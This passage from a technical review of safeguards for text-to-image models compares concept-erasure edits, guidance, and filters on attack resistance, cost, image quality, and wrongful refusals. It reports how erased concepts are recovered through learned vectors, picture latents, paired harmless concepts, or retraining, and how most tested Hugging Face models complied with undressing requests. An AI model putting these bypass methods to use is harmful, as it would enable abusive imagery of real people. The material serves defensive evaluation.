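| Learned vector, made without the edited model | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Learned vector, made with the edited model | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Latent from a picture, made without the edited model | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Latent from a picture, made with the edited model | 93% | 95% | 94% |

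In the last two rows, generation starts from a noisy latent computed from an existing picture, with an empty prompt. An edit that works through the erased word then has little to act on. This fits UCE's rate of 95%, since UCE changes only how text enters the denoiser. When the prompt named the erased object, the object came back less often, but still in more than half of the pictures when the latent came from the edited model.

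Receler's adversarial training protected it against adversarial text and against learned vectors made without access to the edited model. It gave almost no protection against latents derived from pictures, so robustness to one kind of input is poor evidence of robustness to another.

For some purposes, the picture-based results are less serious than they look, because the starting latent already contains much of the original picture. A person who recovers an airplane this way must have had a picture of one. The risk is greater when a service lets people edit pictures, because they may want to alter a forbidden image or a real person's photograph. Weng and colleagues tested only ordinary objects, so the rates for nudity or gore could be quite different.

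IRECE is a partial repair that guides an edited model during generation. At one step, the program uses attention maps to find the region that matches the erased concept and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. For latents made with the edited model and an empty prompt, this lowered the reappearance rate from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE and from 94% to 42% for Receler. More than a third of the objects still came back with each method, so a service that accepts uploads should also check both the uploaded picture and the result with an image filter.

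### Harmless parts, harmful combinations

A user can also obtain a harmful picture without any attack, by asking for two permitted things together. In April 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues used TwoHamsters, their prompts for 51 pairs such as a syringe with white powder, to test 13 models. Ten take only text, and the results for five of them show the main trend:

| Generator | Drew both concepts | Avoided the harmful meaning | Avoided it when both concepts were present |
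|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61% | 44.8% | 9.9% |
| SDXL | 77% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Models that follow their prompts better produce the harmful combination more often. The other three models, one of them a commercial service, can also merge or edit uploaded pictures. When both concepts appeared, these models avoided the harmful meaning in 4% to 7% of pictures made from text and in 23% to 30% of those made by merging or editing.

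FLUX.1's 1.6% makes it look worse relative to the other models than it is, because Zhang, Liang and colleagues used FLUX.1 to select the prompts. They discarded prompts when its picture did not match the intended concepts, and experts then removed those whose picture did not show the intended harm. FLUX.1 was therefore almost certain to fail on the prompts that remained. The trend does not depend on FLUX.1, however, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4, which were not used to select prompts, avoided the harmful meaning in only 3% and 2% of the pictures that contained both concepts.

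These rates could also depend on the judge, a classifier that Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained to recognise the concepts and the harm. If it learned to treat any image containing both concepts as harmful, it would give low scores to any model that draws well. They report that its classifications agree with human judgement, but acknowledge that a fixed classifier can only approximate meanings that depend on culture and context.

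#### Filters

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested existing filters on safe generated pictures and harmful combinations generated with FLUX.1, with about ten harmful pictures for each safe one. They report catch rates, accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that are right). The false alarm rates below follow from those figures.

| Filter | What it checks | Harmful combinations caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
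|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| MHSC | Picture | 21% | 1% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 25% | 1% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 47% | 1% |
| Q16 | Picture | 53% | 1% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92% | 35% |

The safety checker's complete failure is unsurprising, since its hidden concepts are explicit and a picture of a syringe and powder contains nothing explicit. LlavaGuard, which can take a written policy as input, missed more than half of the combinations.

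Checking the prompt seems to work much better, and the combined filter catches 92%. But it also flags about a third of the safe cases, and its reported precision is 97% only because so few of the test cases were safe. If 1% of a service's requests asked for harmful combinations and the filters performed as they did in this test, only about 3% of the combined filter's alarms would be correct, compared with about 30% for Q16 alone. Neither choice is good, though, because Q16 would miss nearly half of the harmful pictures.

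#### Fine-tuned detectors

The filters may have been trained on too few examples of this kind of harm. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained MHSC and PerspectiveVision on half of the TwoHamsters samples and tested them on the rest. MHSC's catch rate rose from 21% to 91%, and PerspectiveVision's from 25% to 85%.

In that test, the detectors' training data had included every pair of concepts, but in different pictures. The researchers then trained new versions on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. The catch rates fell to 68% for MHSC and 70% for PerspectiveVision. These rates are still far higher than before the training, so the training also improved detection of pairs it did not include.

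MHSC had a higher catch rate but also raised many more false alarms. Its catch rate and F1 score together imply that about a third of its alarms on familiar pairs were wrong, as were about half of those on new pairs. A provider can still use such a detector for combinations it already knows about, but it can't list every combination in advance, because a new meme can make a previously innocent pair harmful.

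#### Concept erasure

To test internal safeguards, Zhang, Liang and colleagues tried nine methods on SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. Seven were edits or related erasure methods. The other two, a negative prompt and a system prompt, changed only the text given to the model.

The unprotected model produced the harmful combination for 77% of the prompts. KSCU, the most effective method, lowered this to 55%, a relative reduction (erasure proportion) of 28%. ESD lowered it to 60%, UCE to 61% and the negative prompt to 66%. The two best picture filters did better than KSCU, with LlavaGuard catching 47% of the harmful pictures and Q16 catching 53%, but the others caught 25% or less. The comparison is imperfect because the filters judged pictures from FLUX.1.

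Most of KSCU's improvement came from drawing less of what the prompt asked for. The share of pictures with both concepts fell from 81% to 61%. Pictures with both were still harmful 87% of the time, down from 94%. Had that rate stayed at 94%, the drop in pictures with both concepts would still have produced about nine tenths of the improvement.

The methods also affected pairs that nobody had tried to erase. For such pairs, unprotected SDXL drew both concepts in 89% of the pictures, but with the nine methods applied it did so in only 67% to 78%. Part of the problem may be that developers built most of these methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues ran them with default settings. But tuning can't change the fact that a syringe and a white powder are both legitimate subjects, and an edit that suppresses either can spoil a picture of a nurse preparing an injection or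 a baker weighing flour. Even COGFD, which comes from earlier research on harmful combinations, avoided the harmful meaning in only 12% of the pictures that contained both concepts.

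## Comparing the costs in computing, image quality and wrongful refusals

Editing a model's weights takes computing time once, while guidance takes some for every picture. Which method uses less computing time overall depends mainly on how many pictures the system generates before the safeguard needs replacing.

### Training time and time per picture

Chen and colleagues timed how long it took to train each method to erase one concept on a single graphics processor. MACE took about a minute, UCE just over two minutes and ESD-u almost seven. SPM, which adds small adapters to the denoiser, took about two and a half hours, and AdvUnlearn took ten. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion need no training.

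Park and colleagues timed generation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. A picture took 5.5 seconds without a safeguard, 7.7 with CALM and 17.7 with STG, which has to compute gradients through the denoiser.

CALM's overhead of 39% is about what one would expect from its design. The unprotected system runs the denoiser twice at each step, with and without the prompt, or 100 times per picture. During the first 15 steps, CALM adds two runs for each harm category that matches the prompt, so one matching category adds 30 runs and three add 90.

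Counting denoiser runs per step also gives a rough estimate of the computing needed for methods that Park and colleagues did not time. Safe Latent Diffusion needs a third run at every step, which increases the denoiser's computation by about half. A negative prompt that replaces the empty prompt adds no computation. FLUX.1 normally needs only one run per step, so a method that compares the prompted, unprompted and unsafe predictions would triple its computation.

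To find the break-even point, divide the training time $T$ by the extra time that guidance takes per picture:

$$n=\frac{T}{t_{\text{guided}}-t_{\text{unprotected}}}$$

CALM adds 7.69 − 5.52 = 2.17 seconds, and STG adds 12.18 seconds. After $n$ pictures, guidance has used as much time as the edit took to train.

| Edit | Training time | Break-even with CALM | Break-even with STG |
|---|---|---|---|
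| MACE | 1 min 3 s | 29 pictures | 5 pictures |
| UCE | 2 min 11 s | 60 | 11 |
| ESD-u | 6 min 37 s | 183 | 33 |
| SPM | 2 h 33 min | 4,240 | 755 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10 h 5 min | 16,700 | 2,980 |

These figures are rough because the two groups may have used different hardware. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on an A100. If Park and colleagues used a processor half as fast, every figure in the last two columns doubles. AdvUnlearn's training time is also uncertain. Its developers reported 1,000 rounds of 79 seconds each, which would put the break-even with CALM at about 36,400 pictures.

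CALM's average overhead also depends on the type of request. Park and colleagues timed CALM on prompts from harmful collections, but it makes no correction when a prompt matches none of its harm categories. If only one request in ten triggered a correction, the average overhead would be about 0.2 seconds and the break-even with AdvUnlearn would rise to about 167,000 pictures.

A busy service would still pass that number quickly, so on computing alone it should prefer an edit. Someone who generates a few hundred pictures a month would need years to make up the ten hours AdvUnlearn takes to train. This matters less with newer edits. In its developers' tests, TEA resisted attacks about as well as AdvUnlearn. It trained in five seconds, less than the extra time CALM needs for three pictures.

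Edits generally add no computation after training, but SPM adds some during generation because it measures how close each prompt is to the erased concept.

Most filters run once per picture, while the denoiser runs about 100 times. A small classifier like SafeGuider's uses a vector the text encoder has already computed, so it should add almost no computing time. The Stable Diffusion safety checker adds one pass through an image encoder. A large vision-language model that writes out its reasons is much slower, and a provider should time it on its own hardware. A filter that took half a second per picture would match UCE's training time after 262 pictures and AdvUnlearn's after about 72,600.

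A prompt filter also saves the 5.5 seconds of generation whenever it refuses a request. An image filter can't save that time because it checks the finished image, and if the user tries again, the system generates another one.

### Upkeep

The break-even calculation leaves out most of the work of maintaining a safeguard. When a policy forbids something new, a developer has to edit the weights again, but can often extend guidance by adding words. A language model wrote CALM's pairs of terms, and Park and colleagues had two other models each write a new version of the whole list. With the three lists, the attack success rate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts ranged from 12% to 21%, compared with 96% for the unprotected model. In a smaller test on 30 prompts, using a random quarter of the list instead of all of it made little difference. The list therefore seems easy to replace, although a provider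 would want to know which list it had before relying on the 12% figure.

Editing methods that learn from pictures need a set of them to train on. Chen and colleagues generated 600 for their broadest test, which takes 55 minutes at 5.5 seconds each, far longer than MACE's one minute of training. Some methods may need fewer, since MACE did about as well with 20 pictures as with larger sets, but SalUn depended more on having many.

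A new version of the generator usually requires a new edit or a new sparse autoencoder. CALM takes less work to update, because Park and colleagues only had to re-encode its terms with the new model's text encoder.

Either way, the developer must test the result, which can take far longer than a fast edit. To test each method, Chen and colleagues generated 8,015 pictures from unsafe prompts and 10,000 from everyday captions. At 5.5 seconds per picture, that takes almost 28 hours, about 760 times as long as training UCE. Adding CALM's overhead to every picture would raise this to 38 hours. A developer choosing between two edits that train in minutes can therefore ignore the difference in training time.

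Human review costs even more. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each picture, checking the 8,015 from unsafe prompts takes about 67 hours. A provider does this once per version, but if it has people review a filter's alarms, it needs them for as long as the service runs.

### Image quality on everyday captions

To measure the effect on ordinary pictures, Chen and colleagues generated one image for each of 10,000 COCO captions. They also used ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences between pictures, which gives higher scores to pictures people should prefer. The CLIP scores in the table are multiplied by 100.

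| Safeguard | FID | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 24.0 | 25.5 | 0.02 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 27.7 | 24.7 | −0.11 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 33.4 | 23.8 | −0.31 |
| ESD-x | 18.6 | 25.1 | −0.17 |
| ESD-u | 17.8 | 24.7 | −0.30 |
| MACE | 51.2 | 16.4 | −1.88 |

All three measures get worse as Safe Latent Diffusion gets stronger. Its maximum preset removed the most unsafe content in the same group's tests, but it also does the most harm to everyday pictures.

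ESD-u has the best FID of all the methods, but its ImageReward score is almost the same as that of the maximum preset, whose FID is nearly twice as high. A developer could therefore conclude that ESD-u is far better for ordinary users or about the same, depending on which measure they used.

MACE is worst on every measure, but the result may not apply to a narrower edit. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, used MACE to erase only nudity and measured an FID of 18.8, compared with 17.9 for the unprotected model. The two studies' results most likely differ because Chen and colleagues were suppressing violence and horror as well. They also found that more training data tended to lower image quality.

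Another reason not to mix FID values from separate studies is that their baselines differ. Park and colleagues measured 24.5 for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, well above the 17.8 that Chen and colleagues reported for ESD-u. In Park and colleagues' test, CALM scored 24.7, UCE 25.3, SAFREE 26.4, ESD 27.8 and Safe Latent Diffusion 28.9. When they added Safety-Guided Flow to Safe Latent Diffusion, the FID rose to 36.4, though the combination stopped many more attacks.

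STG had an FID of 21.7, better than the unprotected model's, which means that as a set its pictures looked more like real photographs. But they matched their captions slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 0.306 against the unprotected model's 0.312.

### Why averages hide local damage

FID compares two collections of pictures without using their captions. Shuffling all 10,000 pictures so that each had the wrong caption would not change the FID. A safeguard can therefore get a good score even if it makes the model draw a convincing kitchen when the caption describes a hospital.

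CLIP score does compare each picture with its caption, but the average hides damage that affects only a few captions. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 captions describe medical scenes, and that a safeguard ruins all 20, lowering their CLIP scores from 0.31 to 0.20. The average falls by

$$\frac{20}{10{,}000}\times 0.11=0.00022$$

which disappears when the result is rounded to three decimal places. Every picture of the nurse and the soldier could be useless without any visible change in the published score.

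Such damage is likely to occur with prompts that are close to the forbidden concept or ask for several things at once, so developers who want to find it have to test those prompts.

### Concepts close to the erased one

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Side Effect Evaluation. It covers 79 everyday objects from COCO in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture. The prompts describe each object with every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, including combinations that leave out some or all of these attributes. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

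They erased concepts at different levels of this hierarchy with six editing methods and generated four images per prompt. Erasing "car" should also remove red cars but leave buses alone. They also tested whether attributes moved to the wrong object, for example by erasing "couch" and then prompting for a blue couch and a potted plant. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, evaluated with CLIP.

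| Edit | Erased concepts still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% | 35% |
| UCE | 30% | 67% | 52% |
| RECE | 23% | 58% | 57% |
| MACE | 29% | 55% | 59% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55% | 60% |
| ESD | 33% | 54% | 61% |
| SPM | 34% | 53% | 61% |

Even with UCE, which did the least collateral damage of the six methods, the edited model failed to draw a third of the concepts it should have kept. Three vision-language models that answered questions about the pictures gave nearly the same results, so the finding doesn't depend on which one was used. The loss was largest for concepts close to the erased one, as expected from how these edits work. After the researchers erased "blue couch", for example, none of the edited models in their illustration could draw a blue chair.

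The last column shows what happens to the rest of the description when an object disappears. After the edit removes the couch, the word "blue" is still in the prompt, and the model often applies it to the plant. In another example, erasing a wooden bench produced a wooden bird. The unprotected model makes this mistake in about a third of the pictures, and the edits raise that rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. An edit against gore could similarly remove a wound but put the blood on the nurse's uniform, though Saha and colleagues tested only sizes, colours and materials.

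Edits to broad words had the opposite fault of removing too little. When the researchers erased "vehicle", vehicles still appeared in 92% to 95% of the pictures whose prompts named a particular kind, such as a car or a bus, compared with 96% without any edit. Such an edit would give almost no protection and still have side effects.

One remedy is to erase every variant of an object by name. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the variants one after another removed the object better than erasing them all at once. But they judged this by how often the erased object still appeared, so the result doesn't show how much more the repeated edits damage everything else. Erasing variants one after another also takes longer, and at UCE's speed of about two minutes per edit, 63 variants would take 2 hours 18 minutes.

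The erased concepts in this test are all ordinary objects, which are closely related to many of the other prompts. An edit against nudity or gore may do less damage to pictures of chairs and buses. Checking whether it damages pictures of clothed people or medical care requires a different test.

### Scenes with several objects

Komaei Koma and colleagues studied how erasing nudity affects pictures of harmless scenes. They compared 17 variants of safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4, nearly all of them edits, using two tests of composition. T2I-CompBench++ scores how well pictures reproduce the colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. GenEval checks simpler requests, such as one object, two objects or an object of a certain colour.

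They also tested prompts much closer to the boundary of a policy. A language model rewrote 200 nudity prompts from I2P to remove only the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". A visual question-answering model then scored how well the pictures matched the rewritten prompts. The table includes the safeguards with the most informative results. "Composition" is the average score on T2I-CompBench++.

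| Safeguard | Nudity prompts stopped | FID | Composition | Both of two objects drawn | Score on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 17.9 | 0.321 | 35% | 0.273 |
| SPM | 59% | 18.0 | 0.322 | 32% | 0.265 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 18.2 | 0.324 | 27% | 0.268 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 18.3 | 0.321 | 34% | 0.233 |
| ESD | 93% | 18.0 | 0.287 | 24% | 0.248 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 18.8 | 0.267 | 24% | 0.173 |
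| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 18.5 | 0.203 | 20% | 0.097 |
| SalUn | 100% | 23.0 | 0.166 | 4% | 0.070 |

AdvUnlearn is the clearest example of a loss in quality that FID barely reflects. Its FID is only 0.6 above the unprotected model's, but its composition score is 37% lower and its score on the rewritten prompts 64% lower. In pictures with several objects, it often left out the first one. Testing only on GenEval's easiest prompts would have missed much of this, because AdvUnlearn drew single objects as reliably as the unprotected model did.

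AdvUnlearn is one of the strongest edits against adversarial prompts, but it is much less likely to draw a clothed person as the user described. This is a serious drawback because the request is permitted.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure consistently damages composition, but their own results are less discouraging. ACE stopped 199 of the 200 nudity prompts without lowering the average composition score, and it slightly improved the GenEval average. One version of another method, ResAlign, stopped all 200 and lost only 3% on composition. Losses were larger on the rewritten prompts, about 15% for ACE and 11% for ResAlign, so the damage seems to be concentrated near the erased concept. However, the erasure test used plain prompts, so it can't show whether ACE or ResAlign would withstand the attacks that AdvUnlearn was built to resist. The trade-off may come mainly from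 making erasure robust to such attacks.

Guidance also has side effects of this kind. SAFREE, which does not change the weights, lost 8% on composition and 12% on the rewritten prompts.

Some of the percentages rest on very few pictures. UCE's GenEval score for placing objects correctly fell by 38.5%, but the unprotected model scored only about 3% on this task, and the figures fit a fall from 13 correct pictures to 8 out of 400. Stable Diffusion 1.4 places objects so poorly that the test can hardly show whether an edit has made it worse. Developers should repeat these tests on a newer generator, which has more ability to lose.

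SPM did well here, though it kept the fewest concepts in Saha and colleagues' test. Both results are probably due to the way SPM weakens its own effect on prompts far from the erased concept. Most scenes in the composition tests are far from nudity, so SPM barely changes them, but a blue chair and a blue couch are close enough that erasing one also affects the other. UCE did comparatively well in both studies, so it is the safer choice for preserving other content, but it is much easier to attack than AdvUnlearn.

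A stronger safeguard may also be less precise about which parts of a picture it suppresses. Chen and colleagues compared how much each nudity safeguard reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced exposed feet, armpits and bellies. The gap between the two reductions was 12 percentage points for Safe Latent Diffusion's medium preset and 4 for its maximum preset. Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because the gap has to shrink as a safeguard approaches removing everything. Even so, a user of the maximum preset may have trouble getting a picture of someone barefoot on a beach.

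### Refusals that users can see

A filter's wrongful refusals are easier to count than the pictures spoiled by editing a model's weights. *OVERT* counts a request as refused when the system returns no picture or a completely masked one.

Its developers started mostly from harmless questions that language models tend to refuse and had Google's Gemini turn them into image prompts. One asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the game Minecraft. Gemini then removed prompts that it judged harmful. People checked a sample of 100 from each category and agreed, in every category, that more than 92% of the prompts that had passed were harmless. Finally, the developers kept the prompts that Chameleon, an open model from Meta, refused most often.

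They tested five systems from early 2025 or earlier, with 200 prompts in each category. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused in the two privacy categories. DALL·E 3 appears twice because OpenAI offered it both through a programming interface (API) and inside ChatGPT.

| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3, API | DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
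| Privacy, individual | 36% | 7.5% | 88% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Privacy, public | 17.5% | 22% | 91% | 3% | Under 1% |

An image generator's refusal rate can depend heavily on how people access it. DALL·E 3 refused almost twelve times as many prompts about individual privacy in ChatGPT as through the API. The generator's weights can hardly explain this difference, so most of the refusals must come from the surrounding system, probably from the language model that handles the conversation. A provider that wants fewer wrongful refusals may therefore reduce them more by changing its checks than by changing its image model.

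A single average also hides differences between the two categories. Imagen 3 refused individual-privacy prompts twice as often as public ones, while the DALL·E 3 API did the reverse, so a news organisation and a family photo service would rank the two systems differently.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 ran with the old safety checker, which screens for explicit pictures, not pictures like these. Its low refusal rate is therefore little evidence of how the checker would treat pictures of a life-drawing class. FLUX1.1 Pro ran with its strictest safety setting, so customers who choose a looser one should get fewer refusals.

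Across systems and categories, those that refused more harmless prompts also tended to respond safely to more harmful ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. *OVERT* describes this as a fundamental trade-off. The pattern would be expected if the systems differed mainly in how strict their thresholds were, because a stricter threshold raises both rates. But the result comes from only five systems, and it doesn't rule out that a better classifier could improve one rate without worsening the other. The comparison of text classifiers at equal false alarm rates showed that some filters distinguish harmful from harmless prompts better than others.

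*OVERT* also shows that its procedure can produce new prompts for a different policy, which is probably its most useful result for a provider. A hospital publisher could use it to generate several hundred prompts for permitted scenes of surgery and wound care, then have medical staff check them.

### Changes that users can't see

When a filter wrongly refuses the picture of the nurse, the user knows something has gone wrong and can reword the prompt, complain or go elsewhere. The provider has a record of the refusal and can count such cases. A reviewer who agrees with the complaint can release the picture or run the same prompt without the filter.

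An internal safeguard might instead return a nurse beside a soldier with no wound. The user may blame the wording of the prompt and try again several times, or may not notice. A missing wound is obvious, but a medical training picture with a dressing in the wrong place could end up in use. The provider's records don't mark the picture as altered, so the provider may have no complaint to review or refusal to count.

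Appeals against wrongful refusals are also harder to grant when the weights have been edited. A provider can switch off guidance for a single request if the software allows it, but it can't do the same with an edit, because the same weights serve everyone. It has to keep a copy of the original model, which it wanted to avoid using, and run the request on that. Someone who has only the edited weights can't establish what the edit changed.

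*OVERT* would miss these silent failures. The rewritten prompts that Komaei Koma and colleagues used come closer to measuring them, but their scores also include the base model's ordinary drawing errors. Comparing pictures generated with and without the safeguard separates those errors from the failures the safeguard causes. At 5.5 seconds per picture, generating both versions for 1,000 permitted prompts takes about three hours, and then someone has to check the pairs.

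Rewriting prompts can replace a visible refusal with a change the user isn't told about. *OVERT* tested rewriting as a way to reduce refusals and found that it often altered what the user had asked for. The refusal rate may therefore fall while just as many users are disappointed.

Some guidance methods, including CALM and Concept Removal Guidance, correct a picture only when a threshold is passed. The software could therefore record each correction, notify the user and offer a review. An edited model has no separate correction step that the software could report.

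## Choosing and combining safeguards

The choice of safeguard depends above all on who controls the running system. A company that serves a model through its own website or programming interface controls the weights, the code and the computers. A developer that releases open weights loses control of all three as soon as someone downloads the files. A platform that hosts other people's models controls the computers, but outside developers write the code and choose the weights.

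Anyone with the code can remove filters and guidance, and anyone with the weights can retrain an edited model or go back to an unedited copy. So no safeguard is permanent once the person it is meant to restrain has the files. Safeguards do differ in how much skill, time and computing power it takes to remove them.

Chen and colleagues class both guidance and Stable Diffusion's safety checker as post-hoc methods. They recommend guidance where computing power is scarce, but warn that users may easily get around such methods where security matters. An adversarial prompt can defeat a weak guidance setting wherever the model runs, which is a different problem from users removing the safeguard, since that requires access to the code.

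### A company that serves its own model

Users of a hosted service can enter prompts, upload pictures and try again, but they can't switch off the safeguards. The company can therefore ignore how hard a safeguard is to remove, and choose by what it lets through and what drawbacks it has. This favours filters as the main defence, because the company can adjust them without changing the generator, and can count and reverse wrongful refusals. An edit or a guidance method can add protection against harms that the filters often miss, provided it leaves permitted pictures mostly intact.

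Providers' accounts of their own systems fit this reasoning. OpenAI checks requests, inputs and finished pictures in ChatGPT Images 2.5. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI also claims to have filtered the training data for the older DALL·E 3, and that it trained separate classifiers for subjects such as pornography and violence. Black Forest Labs lists filtering and adversarial training for FLUX.1 Kontext. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* describes Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT as having safeguards against requests to undress or sexualise people.

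Outsiders can rarely check these layers one by one, so they have to test the system as a whole. According to EURweb, the company White Circle found in autumn 2026 that newer image models from OpenAI and Google produced forbidden nudity in its tests more often than their predecessors, with the rate rising from 3.3% to 7.8% for OpenAI and from 9.5% to 20.7% for Google. A company should therefore repeat all its tests whenever it changes the generator, even if the filters stay the same.

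A hosted service can also count each user's attempts. If its checks stop 95% of forbidden requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to $1-0.95^3$, or 14%.

The same rule can also penalize users who make only permitted requests. If the checks wrongly block 2% of permitted requests, a user who makes 100 permitted requests has a 32% chance of reaching the limit. The company should have a person review the account before suspending it, or count only blocks for the most serious content.

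### A developer that releases open weights

If a developer includes a safety checker with its model, the checker runs for everyone who uses the package unchanged. But it offers no protection when someone builds different software around the same weights.

The main argument for edits is that they are part of the weights, so they also reach apps whose developers never add a safeguard of their own. There seem to be many such apps. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, had a language model read the source code of well-liked Hugging Face apps that output images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Unless the other 97% call an outside service with its own checks, their only protection is whatever the model's weights provide.

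The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that combats child sexual abuse material, also wants safeguards inside image generators. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025.

Edits to a model's weights can also be reversed by retraining, and only one person has to do it. Once that person publishes the retrained weights, others can use them without knowing how to retrain a model. Removing a model from one website doesn't end access to it either. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

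Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people download a model intending to misuse it. Of these, 700 will use it only as it comes, 280 can remove a filter, and 20 can retrain the weights. A perfect filter stops 700 people and a perfect edit to the weights stops 980. If someone then publishes a version without the safeguard, and half of the people it had stopped find that version, the filter stops 350 people and the edit 490. Publication halves the number of people each safeguard stops, which is a reason to expect less from edits but not to prefer filters.

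The edits that work best on a hosted service may work poorly in an open release. AdvUnlearn and TEA resist adversarial prompts very well, but they change only the text encoder, and a user can put the original encoder back. Edits to the denoiser are harder to swap out, but the edits that best resisted Lu and colleagues' attempts to recover erased concepts also did the most damage to the model's other images.

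When a developer trains a model from scratch, cleaning the training data leaves less unwanted content in the model for anyone to recover, though users can still teach the finished model something new. A developer who edits the weights has to do so before the first release, because anyone who kept the earlier weights can go on using them.

Overall, edits and cleaned data are the better choice for an open release, because they work by default and make misuse harder for anyone who tries to get around them. A developer should test the edited weights by retraining them briefly as well as by trying adversarial prompts. A filter that is on by default is also worth including, but the developer shouldn't rely on it to stop anyone determined to remove it.

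### A platform that hosts other people's models

Hugging Face distributes model weights and loses control of them when someone downloads them. It also runs Spaces, small apps that let people use a model in a web browser. The developer of a Space decides whether it has a filter. A visitor can't switch that filter off but can look for another Space without one.

In a July 2026 report for AI Forensics, a European non-profit, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking listed as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress that person. Seven of the nine models complied.

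These nine models were ranked by relevance, although some press reports call them the nine most popular. Most of the models a visitor would see first had no effective safeguard against an undisguised request, so an attacker would not have needed adversarial prompts. The result doesn't show how often people misuse each model.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also put up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people ask for. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

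Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound, because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual content. But the figure could be too high, because people who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers recorded no accounts, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests.

Even so, about 61% of all requests sought to sexualise a person, and a share this large strengthens the case for filtering. Suppose that a platform forbids all of these requests, and that its filter catches 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 3% of permitted ones. About 98% of the flagged requests would then be forbidden ones, compared with 24% at a service where only 1% of requests are forbidden. The objection that most refusals would fall on innocent users is therefore weak for apps like these. Some of the people in the pictures may have consented or may not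 exist, which would lower the 98%, but a platform can't establish either from the upload.

Hugging Face's policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, so the weakness is in enforcement. Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), in a letter to the company, cites press reports that Hugging Face has acknowledged a gap in developers' use of safeguards. The company has also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asks it to explain the technical limits and what the platform, the app's developer and the model's developer each do to prevent misuse.

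The company's claim is plausible if it means one filter for every Space, since Spaces are many different kinds of program. But a platform can test the apps without reading every user's request. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce intimate pictures of people without their consent. A platform could run such a test before it lists an app and after each change to the code, then require an image filter only in the apps that fail. A developer might still find ways to pass the test and misbehave later, so the platform would also need to repeat the test at random times.

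User reports are a weaker substitute. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a Hugging Face spokeswoman says its team works to identify content that breaks the guidelines, including content that people report. With an app that undresses people, a report often arrives after someone has already made the picture.

### The arithmetic of layers

A provider that can use several safeguards gains most when they fail on different requests. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of forbidden requests and that the provider blocks a request if either check flags it. A forbidden request gets through only when both checks miss it:

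$$\text{combined miss rate}=m_1\times m_{2\mid 1}$$

Here $m_1$ is the miss rate of the first check, and $m_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of those misses that the second check also misses. If each check alone has a miss rate of 10% and their errors are independent, $m_{2\mid 1}$ is 10% and the combined miss rate is 1%. If both checks fail on the same prompts, $m_{2\mid 1}$ is 100% and the combined miss rate is still 10%.

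Wrongful refusals go the other way. If the checks wrongly flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of permitted requests, and do so independently, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)$$

If two checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 3.96%. If both wrongly flag the same requests, the combined rate stays at 2%, but the same people are affected every time.

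The next table extends this to more checks. Each check on its own misses 10% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 2% of permitted ones, and the wrongful refusals are independent across checks. The third column assumes that the checks tend to miss the same requests, so each added check misses half of the forbidden requests that reach it.

| Number of checks | Missed, independent errors | Missed, overlapping errors | Wrongful refusals |
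|---|---|---|---|
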